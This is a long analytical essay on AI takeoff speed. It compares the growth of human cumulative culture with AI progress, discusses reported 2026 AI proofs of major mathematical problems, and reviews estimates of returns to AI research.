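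The tests may also not be sensitive enough to detect differences in general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them as apes, despite having much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result. If monkeys and ravens can tie with chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent. The difference in copying is too large to dismiss this way, though each animal or child had only three attempts.

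Human culture and human intelligence may also have improved together, because selection for learning from others may improve an animal's ability to learn alone. If so, we can't cleanly separate how much each contributed. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, where wild orangutans are sociable, with those from Borneo, where they are more solitary. The Sumatran animals were better at solving problems, as we would expect if selection for social learning has this effect.

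### How many people share what they know

If accumulated culture matters more than individual brains, technology should depend on how many people learn from one another. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled this mathematically to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago.

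In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than the person they copied, but a few get lucky or hit on an improvement, and the next generation copies the best of them. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Here α is the skill lost in a typical attempt at copying, and β measures how much the learners' results vary. Skill improves only if *N* is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 230 people when α is six times β, and about 1,700 for a harder skill with α eight times β. A population that shrank from 4,000 to 1,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, even though nobody had become less intelligent.

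Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected both the model and its account of Tasmania in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They found that population size stops mattering if children learn only from their parents or copy whatever is most common, and they cited fieldwork suggesting that parents do most of the teaching in small societies. They also argued that people who lose their best net-maker could practise more, trade, or accept catching fewer fish.

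In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. Skill then changes more slowly, but the population needed to maintain it stays the same. This seems a good answer unless people almost never learn from experts. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) had earlier tested the assumptions of Henrich's model and found that it largely held up.

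The evidence from Tasmania is weaker than the model. Henrich originally thought that the Tasmanians had also given up fishing, but he noted that the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a later review of the archaeology found that the islanders lost simple bone tools but made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. Henrich and colleagues say little in their theory depends on Tasmania.

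Results from elsewhere are mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population size does. *Expanding the causal menu* cites a count in which more than two-thirds of all tests failed to support the population hypothesis. Henrich and colleagues object that many of these tests used census figures, when the relevant number is how many people share knowledge, including with neighbouring groups. The objection is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because that number is much harder to measure.

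Laboratory results also conflict on whether larger groups build up more skill. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger or better-connected groups did. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Only those who saw one person's work improved over successive generations of participants, and they did no better than people working alone. Those who saw more may have had too much to remember.

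In Henrich's equation, software that copies a skill exactly has an α of zero, so it never loses the skill, however few copies there are. But the number of learners enters only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand to a million adds no more than going from one to a thousand. If all the copies also behave identically, β is zero and extra copies add nothing, so perfect copying wouldn't by itself make a million AIs inventive.

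### Why other species did not take off

Pope's overhang depends on animals losing nearly everything they learned when they died. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that animals have many ways to pass on what they learn. *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Birch and Heyes, 2020) describes dolphins in Western Australia that wear sponges on their beaks to probe the sea floor for food. Daughters learn this from their mothers, and mothers who do it have more offspring. Young chimpanzees learn from older ones how to fish for termites with sticks. Kulveit adds that about a tenth of the neurons in certain parts of the monkey brain respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. He thinks animals had already evolved to use a great deal of their brainpower for imitation.

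This is a problem for Pope's argument. By his arithmetic, preserving even a tiny share of what brains learn would outpace genetic evolution. If so many species could preserve some of it, many of them should have exploited the overhang, yet only humans took off.

Pope answered that the other channels had reached capacity. Suppose genes add one unit of useful information per generation, and mothers can teach their young at most 100 units. After 1,000 generations, the species has 1,100 units instead of the 1,000 it would have from genes alone, and that lead never grows. Human culture raises the rate of accumulation. If it adds 10 units per generation and all of them are kept, the total after 1,000 generations is 11,000, including the 1,000 from genes.

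Evidence from animal culture mostly supports him. Dolphins and chimpanzees have traditions that last for generations without becoming much more elaborate. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes a review that found inconclusive evidence for cumulative culture in chimpanzees, capuchins, macaques and crows. Homing pigeons seem to be a limited exception.

Still, the reply does not explain why the human channel could keep growing. Another participant suggested that this growth required language, since nothing else could carry general knowledge about the world. Kulveit thought this helped his case, because language is more like a piece of code than a quantity of data, and a species might go abruptly from having no such code to having a working one. He imagined a world in which any ancestor who could repeat a certain 128-bit string exactly gained a 50% advantage in reproduction. Animals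 could have had more than enough memory to store the string and still have gone millions of years without finding it.

Birch and Heyes suggest that useful skills at first spread only because people who learned them from their parents had more children, which is no faster than genetic evolution. Later, people began to choose whom to learn from, and good techniques could spread within a lifetime. They think culture itself produced many of the skills this required, including imitation, and that genes supplied little more than better memory, self-control and general learning ability. If they are right, the pace of cultural change could have risen sharply without any sharp change in the brain.

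Kulveit concludes that nobody understands the transition to culture well enough to rule out something similar in AI. He also doubts that AI training is free of large overhangs. His example is GPT-4, which could follow an explanation of something new but retained none of it in the next conversation.

### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo put rough odds on the two claims behind Christiano's argument. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement.

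He considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture:

- It may not be much use to a species that lacks other abilities (40%).
- It may be useful without selection directly favouring it (45%).
- It may be too complex for such a species to evolve (15%).

Only the second fits Christiano's argument well. The other two suggest that AI might also improve abruptly once it has the right supporting abilities, even if developers aim for useful systems all along.

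One reader multiplied the two probabilities and concluded that Ngo should be about 85% confident that Christiano was wrong. Ngo disagreed, because he was objecting to a rebuttal of just one argument for the original claim, and at each step he became less sure that he was asking the right question. He had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Another critic thought the first question was badly put. Simple changes must have existed, or humans would hardly have evolved, and if a simple change can transform an ape, that sounds like a reason to expect a *fast* takeoff. Ngo then asked instead whether monkeys bred for progress towards a technological civilization would get there more smoothly than our ancestors did. Ngo leaned slightly towards no. The critic leaned towards yes, because the breeder would reward the first faint signs of culture, which natural selection did not.

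One candidate for the kind of simple change Ngo first asked about is a shift in the timing of development. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that humans learn so much from others because human babies are helpless. They are mentally alert long before they can move around and explore as young chimpanzees do, so they watch the people looking after them, and the habit lasts. If this hypothesis is right, the answer to Ngo's first question should be yes.

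For the second question, Ngo's main example was AI itself, a field that dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized early versions in their book *Perceptrons*. He added that a neglected idea may have a larger effect the later someone finds it, because more computing power is available by then. Developers can also aim at the wrong thing, for example by training AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hoping other abilities follow.

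The critic replied that the problem lay mostly in what evolution selected for, rather than in how crude a process it was. Even a crude process will improve culture fairly smoothly if it keeps selecting for culture. The argument seems right for abilities that companies test and sell. It is much less reassuring about abilities nobody has thought to measure, and when Ngo wrote in 2020, the ability to build on other AIs' discoveries could easily have been one of them.

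### Which step was the sharp one

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that human abilities rose abruptly at some point, but the archaeological record makes that point surprisingly hard to date. Many of the early dates below come from *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026).

| Years ago | Step | Time until the next step listed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools | 1.5 million years |
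| 1.8 million | Hand-axes | 1.2 million years |
| 600,000 | Tools too complex for one person to invent | 300,000 years |
| 300,000 | More varied tools, and early *Homo sapiens* | 288,000 years |
| 12,000 | Farming | about 7,000 years |
| 5,000 | Writing | about 4,500 years |
| 450 | Scientific revolution | |

The date of 600,000 years ago comes from Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault, who counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. They compared these tools with what chimpanzees and untrained people make and with what results from striking stones at random, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Until 1.8 million years ago, the tools took two to four steps. Over the next 1.2 million years this rose to as many as seven, and after that to as many as 18. People making the most complex tools had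 almost certainly learned from earlier generations.

Other researchers put the start of cumulative culture as early as 2.6 million years ago. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* challenges that date because individuals might have worked out the first techniques for themselves. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences*, which compares chimpanzee tool use with ancient toolmaking, also suggests that the big change came later. It measured how deeply smaller actions were nested within larger ones. The earliest human techniques scored only a little higher than the chimpanzees' and may not have differed from them, while hand-axe techniques scored much higher than both.

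If cumulative culture began about 600,000 years ago, its first effects were slow by modern standards. About 30,000 human generations have passed since then, and people have farmed for only the last 600 or so. Pope would expect a sharp rise once people could pass on a meaningful share of what they learned. There was a sharp rise compared with genetic evolution, but something else must explain why most of the growth in human power came so much later.

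Better brains don't explain the delay either. *The acheulean handaxe* notes that tools began to change much faster after hand-axes disappeared, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, and considers whether an improvement in the brain was the cause. But many signs of modern behaviour appeared at African sites about 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, vanished, and returned thousands of years later. A permanent change in the brain would not produce that pattern. It looks more like knowledge that small groups could lose, as in Henrich's model, though a changing climate could also have played a part.

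In the earlier period, brains and culture are hard to separate. Key gives the example of a small bony projection in the hand that steadies the grip on a large tool. It appears in a fossil from 1.42 million years ago, after the first hand-axes. Earlier hands may already have had it, making the hand-axe possible, or using hand-axes may have favoured people who had it. Key describes similar loops linking diet, brain size and language, in which changes in the body made more culture possible and changes in culture altered what selection favoured.

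Changes in the brain explain little of the growth in human power since farming began. According to *Complexity and technological evolution*, one historical count of outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields began to rise at the start of the scientific revolution. People had changed how they stored, checked and shared what they knew. So the sharpest increase in human power may have come long after cultural accumulation began, from improvements to the process itself.

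### What one case can support

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) sees the shrinking intervals as part of a longer pattern. Primates developed over tens of millions of years, *Homo sapiens* over hundreds of thousands, farming societies over millennia and industrial ones over centuries. An AI takeoff lasting a few years would continue the series. This is suggestive, but whoever makes such a list chooses its entries, and recent events are better recorded and seem more important to us, so almost any list of milestones will have more of them near the end.

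Mowshowitz also argues that the two routes to fast takeoff that Pope accepts are close to what made human culture powerful. AI that helps build better AI resembles people working out how to teach others, and AI that gathers its own training data resembles people creating lessons for their children. Pope said that neither would produce as large a jump as culture did. Mowshowitz asks why not, if AIs capable of human-level research will run much faster than people and in many copies.

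They mainly disagree over whether the human case is evidence at all. Mowshowitz argues that it is. If civilization had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, we would surely be less worried about a sudden rise in AI, so the fact that it didn't must count as some evidence.

Soares thinks that some general feature of learning systems makes sudden jumps likely, and that without it the human jump would have been very surprising. Pope replied that the human jump was almost certain with or without such a feature, because culture removed a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. If he is right, the jump is not evidence for the feature, since it was about equally likely either way.

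The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how confident we are in Pope's explanation. Suppose we initially give Soares's general feature a 20% chance of existing, and assume that if it exists, it made the human jump certain. After we take the jump into account, that chance stays at 20% if the jump was also certain without the feature, but rises to 33% if the jump was 50% likely without it, and to 71% if it was 10% likely. Kulveit's objection, the uncertain date of the transition and the long delay after it all make it hard to be nearly certain of Pope's explanation. The human case should probably move us a little towards Soares's view, but not much further while the causes of the jump remain so unclear.

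Humans are also the only case we have. Only a species that has already accumulated a great deal of knowledge can write about how it did so, so we would find this accumulation in our past whether it was typical of intelligent species or a fluke. Other animals have traditions but did not accumulate knowledge as humans did, which suggests that at least the start was difficult.

Human power grew enormously while human brains stayed much the same, which suggests that AI may not need ever better designs to keep advancing. Humans were also able to accumulate knowledge for a very long time before this ability had dramatic effects. We can't infer from this history how long an AI takeoff would last, because the human timetable depended on 20-year generations, small scattered groups and knowledge that died with the people who held it. The comparison becomes useful for AI only once AI systems produce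 knowledge that people don't already have and that later systems can build on.

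## Whether AI can go beyond what humans have recorded

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. Before then, it was reasonable to expect AI trained on human culture to slow down once it had learned what people already knew. That argument may still hold in other fields, because mathematics is unusual in ways that help AI.

### Catching up, then slowing down

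Human knowledge is much easier to learn than to discover. A student can learn basic calculus in about a year, although some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century took decades to work it out. Teachers have since improved the notation, the order of topics and the exercises.

Nobody has done this work for undiscovered ideas. On this argument, AI would make some easy discoveries just beyond the edge of human knowledge and then slow down. People might even keep up fairly easily.

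*Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026) presents language models as a way to retrieve and synthesize what people have recorded. Much of human culture follows formulas that people hand down as traditions, and a model that has learned them can write a competent business letter or sonnet without contributing any new ideas. For a while, the evidence seemed to support this view. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compared the models of the time to chimpanzees that learn from their troop mates, because the models often struggled with tasks that their training data didn't cover well.

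The opposite view starts from how little of the record any one person knows. To use invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 specialities, which form about 50 million pairs. A researcher who has mastered five of them covers only ten pairs. If even one pair in 10,000 has a useful connection that nobody has noticed, there are about 5,000 possible discoveries, each requiring knowledge of both fields. An AI trained on every field would be better placed to find these connections than any person. The record would then be a culture overhang, a stock of knowledge that people can't fully use because nobody can learn enough of it.

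Wide reading may not help an AI much until it can tell good ideas from bad ones and makes few enough mistakes to build one conclusion on another. If there is such a threshold, the overhang would be a reason to expect capabilities to rise suddenly. But if developers use each model to select better training text for the next, much of the gain would come gradually.

We would expect some early discoveries if either view were right, so a few new results wouldn't be enough to decide between them. Problems that many experts have tried and failed to solve are a better test.

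### Go without human games

In Go, AI surpassed human knowledge without using the human record. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, started with only the rules and played against itself, making random moves at first.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network took a position as input and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search through about 1,600 possible continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger.

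After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played better than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard sequences of moves that players had worked out over centuries, and later preferred some sequences they hadn't known.

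DeepMind also trained a similar network on the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. At least in Go, learning from people was not the best way to become good.

Go is close to an ideal case, though. The rules describe the whole game, so a computer can simulate it perfectly, and every game ends with a clear winner. By playing against itself, the program always has an opponent of its own strength. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second in its first three days, whereas a biologist may wait weeks for one experiment to finish. AlphaGo Zero also never had to decide what was worth working on. Its success shows that AI doesn't have to stop at human ability, but not how far AI would get in fields without these advantages.

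### Two famous problems

Mathematics shares one of these advantages, because mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Two of the results AI produced in 2026 were on the list of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

One concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that, under these equations, a fluid whose motion is smooth at first can reach infinite speed within a finite time. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force acts on it. A vortex then spirals inwards and stretches out long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite.

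About 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, worked on the proof together. They finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. If all 10,000 had run the whole time, their combined running time would equal about 440 years of ordinary working hours for one person. One OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

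The AI agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and they relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa for their proof. By 2023 the two had shown that a simpler set of equations, for fluids without friction, could break down under an external force. They combined infinitely many smooth solutions, but the combined force was not smooth. The prize problem requires a smooth force, and the agents supplied this missing step.

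Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were following the same route with the help of AI. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about their work. The company says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. So it is hard to tell how much the agents worked out independently.

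The other problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It implies a tight limit on the error in a standard formula for estimating how many prime numbers lie below a given number. For example, there are about 2.2 billion billion primes below 10^20, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 18 billion.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis, although the attempt had led to a lesser result on the same subject.

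Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge knew of two different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a setting where they might work together again. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof derives from an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem.

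Marcus (2026) emphasizes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the work took months of guidance from Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, and thinks current AI couldn't have done it alone. The result still counts against the claim that AI is limited to what people have recorded, because nobody had recorded a proof. The need for guidance matters more for takeoff speed, because research that depends on Alpöge can't go much faster than he can. The Navier–Stokes agents needed less guidance, although people still chose the problem and decided when to change direction.

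The dates Patel and Williams give show no sign of a pause at the edge of human knowledge. We would expect at least a pause if AI slowed down there.

| When | What language models could do in mathematics |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Add four-digit numbers, but not reliably |
| 2024 | Solve very few problems from high-school competitions |
| 2025 | Win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
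| May 2026 | Settle the unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known open problem |
| September 2026 | Solve the Navier–Stokes problem |
| October 2026 | Produce 706 significant results, which OpenAI released together |
| November 2026 | Prove the Riemann hypothesis, with Alpöge |

In little more than a year, AI progressed from competition problems, which people had already solved, to some of the most famous unsolved problems. Hardly anyone expected this. In July, one forecasting site still predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

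Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. From Alpöge's description, the proof looks more like a new connection, as we would expect from the culture overhang. So a weaker version of the slowdown claim could still be true. Progress could slow once AI has found most of the useful connections between existing ideas, though nobody knows how many there are.

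### Questions that nobody has asked

Riemann had already stated his hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude knew what they had to prove. Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that finding the right question can be half the work or more. He wrote the essay in August 2026, before either of these proofs, but they don't affect his main point.

Ord compares proof with mathematical work that machines took over earlier. Eminent mathematicians once spent roughly half their working lives on arithmetic, and software has since automated much of the routine work with equations too. He ranks asking good questions and opening up new fields above proof.

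AI can't find good questions by trying every possible one. There are about 10^136 possible 80-character lines of text in an alphabet of 50 characters. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to go through. Even a machine that could settle any statement in a microsecond would not get to the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow find important questions without generating all the unimportant ones.

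New fields matter even more, because they let people ask questions they couldn't previously have put into words. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but it took another two thousand years for anyone to think of them. He also thinks a field's profound and approachable theorems start to run out after a few decades.

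Ord found very little evidence either way on whether AI can ask powerful questions, partly because nobody has a good way to measure this ability. He says AI might learn it very soon.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. He thinks well-scoped problems matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand ideas, so proving one obscure conjecture after another helps only if it leads to a better theory. AI companies can use a method that works even if nobody can explain why, because they mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter.

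Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. An AI researcher he knows, Sholto Douglas, believes someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already recognized the value of its central technique. A patient search through combinations of known ideas might have found it. Such examples are easy to construct once everyone knows which ideas to combine. But AI can try far more combinations than people can, so it has less need to guess which ones will work.

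Patel's reply is persuasive about improvements to current methods, because companies already know what they want to improve and many improvements probably combine known ideas. The reply is less persuasive about a new paradigm, such as the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects. Opening a new field of mathematics requires asking a question that current research doesn't suggest, and finding a new paradigm might too.

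### Why automatic checking matters

An AI can make many mistakes and still produce reliable results if something catches them. Suppose it gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time. An argument of 1,000 steps then has about one chance in 23,000 of being right throughout. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the AI tries again, it needs only about 1,010 attempts to get all 1,000 steps right. Real proofs take more work than this, because a step can be valid without helping to complete the proof.

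Checking by computer also removes the wait for human readers, because Lean makes it possible to trust a proof that nobody has read. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". Alpöge's attempt to write out the Riemann proof for people ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). A referee who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it.

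Developers can use the same kind of check to train a model, rewarding it for every correct proof without asking a person to judge it, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from who won each game. Ord points out that no comparable reward exists for asking good questions.

Lean does not check whether the statement it verifies is the one mathematicians care about. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how much this can matter. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official prize problem allows an external force, but most experts wanted to know what happens without one. Soon after OpenAI published its proof, three mathematicians proved that its method can't work without a contrived force. The proof settles the prize problem as written, but the question most experts cared about was still open in September. In fields where people can't state their goals as exactly,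 an AI could much more often answer the question as written but miss its point.

Much less is known about what AI can discover where there is no automatic check. Naked Capitalism's *AI-Induced Cultural Stagnation Is No Longer Speculation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers connected a text-to-image system to an image-to-text system and ran them in a loop. One run started with a prompt about a prime minister trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal. Whatever the starting prompt, the outputs soon stopped reflecting it and settled on a few generic themes, such as cityscapes and pastoral landscapes.

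The experiment gives good reason to worry about AI that learns from unfiltered AI output, but it is little evidence about whether AI can make discoveries, because nothing in the loop favoured better pictures over worse ones. Human culture would also deteriorate if people copied each other's drawings without caring which were good.

Most science lies between these two cases. Experiments can show that an idea is wrong, but they take time and money, and their results can be ambiguous. AI research is closer to mathematics than most sciences are, because many experiments run entirely on computers. Still, a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and Lambert doubts that any quick test can measure what matters most.

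Yudkowsky believes the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Williams considers the possibility that these methods won't carry over far beyond mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, since there is no definite test for a good wedding. Takeoff depends on how much of AI research can be tested well enough.

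### AI agents that build on one another's discoveries

Cultural accumulation requires later systems to build on earlier discoveries. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) produced a simple form of this with agents that learn by trial and error. Each new agent could watch an agent from the previous generation at work, but the chance of seeing it fell steadily to zero, so the new agent had to manage alone by the end. The new agent scored points only for its own performance, not for imitation. A program then selected the best performer for the next generation to watch.

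The agents had to learn a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals in an unknown order, or find short routes between cities whose positions they couldn't fully see. On each task, later generations did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. On the digits task, they also outperformed the error-prone teachers from their initial training. Agents relied too much on copying if those teachers were too accurate, and got too little practice in learning from others if the teachers were very inaccurate.

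Cook and colleagues also tried a version in which each generation was a complete training run from scratch. On the digits task, agents that had learned from just one earlier generation beat an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations. It had settled too early on what its first experiences taught it. Resetting part of the lone agent's network also helped, which suggests that some of the benefit of generations comes from a fresh start rather than from what the agents inherit.

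People don't seem to gain as much from starting afresh. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), people played simple video games and left written advice for the next player. These chains of players improved at about the same rate as individuals who had unlimited lives, so culture there made up for short lives but gave no further advantage. If developers can keep an AI from getting stuck in early habits, it may not need generations either.

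All three of Cook and colleagues' tasks have a best possible answer, so improvement has to stop once the agents find it, as it did for the homing pigeons. Later experiments gave language models more freedom. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed agents in a simulated world where they could create written artifacts and extend one another's. In some conditions they built long series of connected work, along with rules and institutions. In others their societies collapsed or stopped developing. The agents' intelligence, creativity and number weren't enough without shared records, limits on what each could do alone, and some pressure from their surroundings.

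In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents only messages and a shared text store that constantly decayed, with no memory of their own. The agents began to cooperate without being told to, found ways to manage the store, and kept a coherent body of writing going for longer than the text would have lasted on its own. This shows that AI agents can maintain a tradition, but Jones and Hauert didn't test whether the writing became more useful. Neither experiment produced knowledge that people lacked.

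The Navier–Stokes agents did produce such knowledge, partly by building on one another's results. OpenAI first assigned some easier problems. On one of these, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that a frictionless fluid can break down even without an external force. OpenAI then passed this result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. It also encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way. This resembles how human traditions branch and recombine, but it took days instead of generations. But this is only one case, and people decided when to share results and which problems to drop.

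Lean's library lets such results accumulate over longer periods. When a group of mathematicians wrote a proof of the prime number theorem in Lean, they added definitions and smaller results that anyone can reuse. Lean therefore gets easier to use as more people contribute, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). AI systems can also use the library and add to it. In hundreds of papers and books, mathematicians had already explored what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and they and AI systems can now build on those consequences too. Using the ideas inside the proof will be harder, because a person or an AI first has to find them in 17 million lines of code.

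## Whether research returns, computing power and cycle time allow acceleration

AI systems that build on their own discoveries won't necessarily make new ones at an accelerating rate. Each round of research leaves harder problems for the next, testing many ideas takes a lot of computing power, and every new model takes time to train. Any of these could prevent a software intelligence explosion, or only slow it down. The evidence on all three is thin, and some of it conflicts.

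### Diminishing returns to research

Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

Eth and Davidson give a rough example in their Forethought report. On large problems, the typical kind of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the efficiency growth rate by the growth rate of jobs and degrees gives an *r* of about 4. They warn against putting much weight on this figure, and few programmers work on inventing algorithms.

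Estimates for AI are mostly lower. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three fields of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several published estimates and adds his own for the efficiency of running AI models.

| What improved | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
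|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Training computer vision systems | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges for computer vision and language model training are 90% intervals, and the other two ranges are 95% intervals. Their range for a third field, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is 0.4 to 2.7. Only the range for language model training lies entirely above 1. Chess is the only field in the table with a central estimate below 1. Its progress is also the best documented, because chess programs have ratings for many years, but it has less in common with the AI that would do AI research.

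Tadepalli's own estimate of *r* is just above 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. The staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year after late 2022, and he estimates that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed task. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for 1.24 doublings of staff, or an *r* of 1.07. If staff had grown 2.6-fold a year instead, *r* would have been 0.96.

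### Why the estimates are unreliable

Nobody has a direct record of research effort, so Ho and Whitfill counted the papers published in each field. This leaves out people at AI companies who train models and publish nothing. It also misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network, an idea that draws heavily on computer vision research.

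Counting only the staff of AI companies misses academic research and probably makes *r* look too low. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year and so does the number of researchers at AI companies, which gives an *r* of 1. If academics also contribute and their number hardly grows, total effort might double only every two years, which would give an *r* of 2.

Progress is hard to measure too. For most fields, researchers have only an average growth rate, so they assume that software improved at a steady pace. One guess, from an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Some estimates of *r* assumed that it falls only threefold. A tenfold improvement contains about twice as many doublings as a threefold one, so using the tenfold figure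 would alone roughly double those estimates.

Most of the estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a model once trained. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research yields similar returns for training and running models.

Eth and Davidson tried to correct for what the estimates leave out. They thought that improvements made after a model's main training might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that entirely new abilities might double it again. This gave a range of about 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress had happened while the supply of chips was growing. These adjustments are at least as large as the differences between the fields, so the final range is mostly a matter of judgement.

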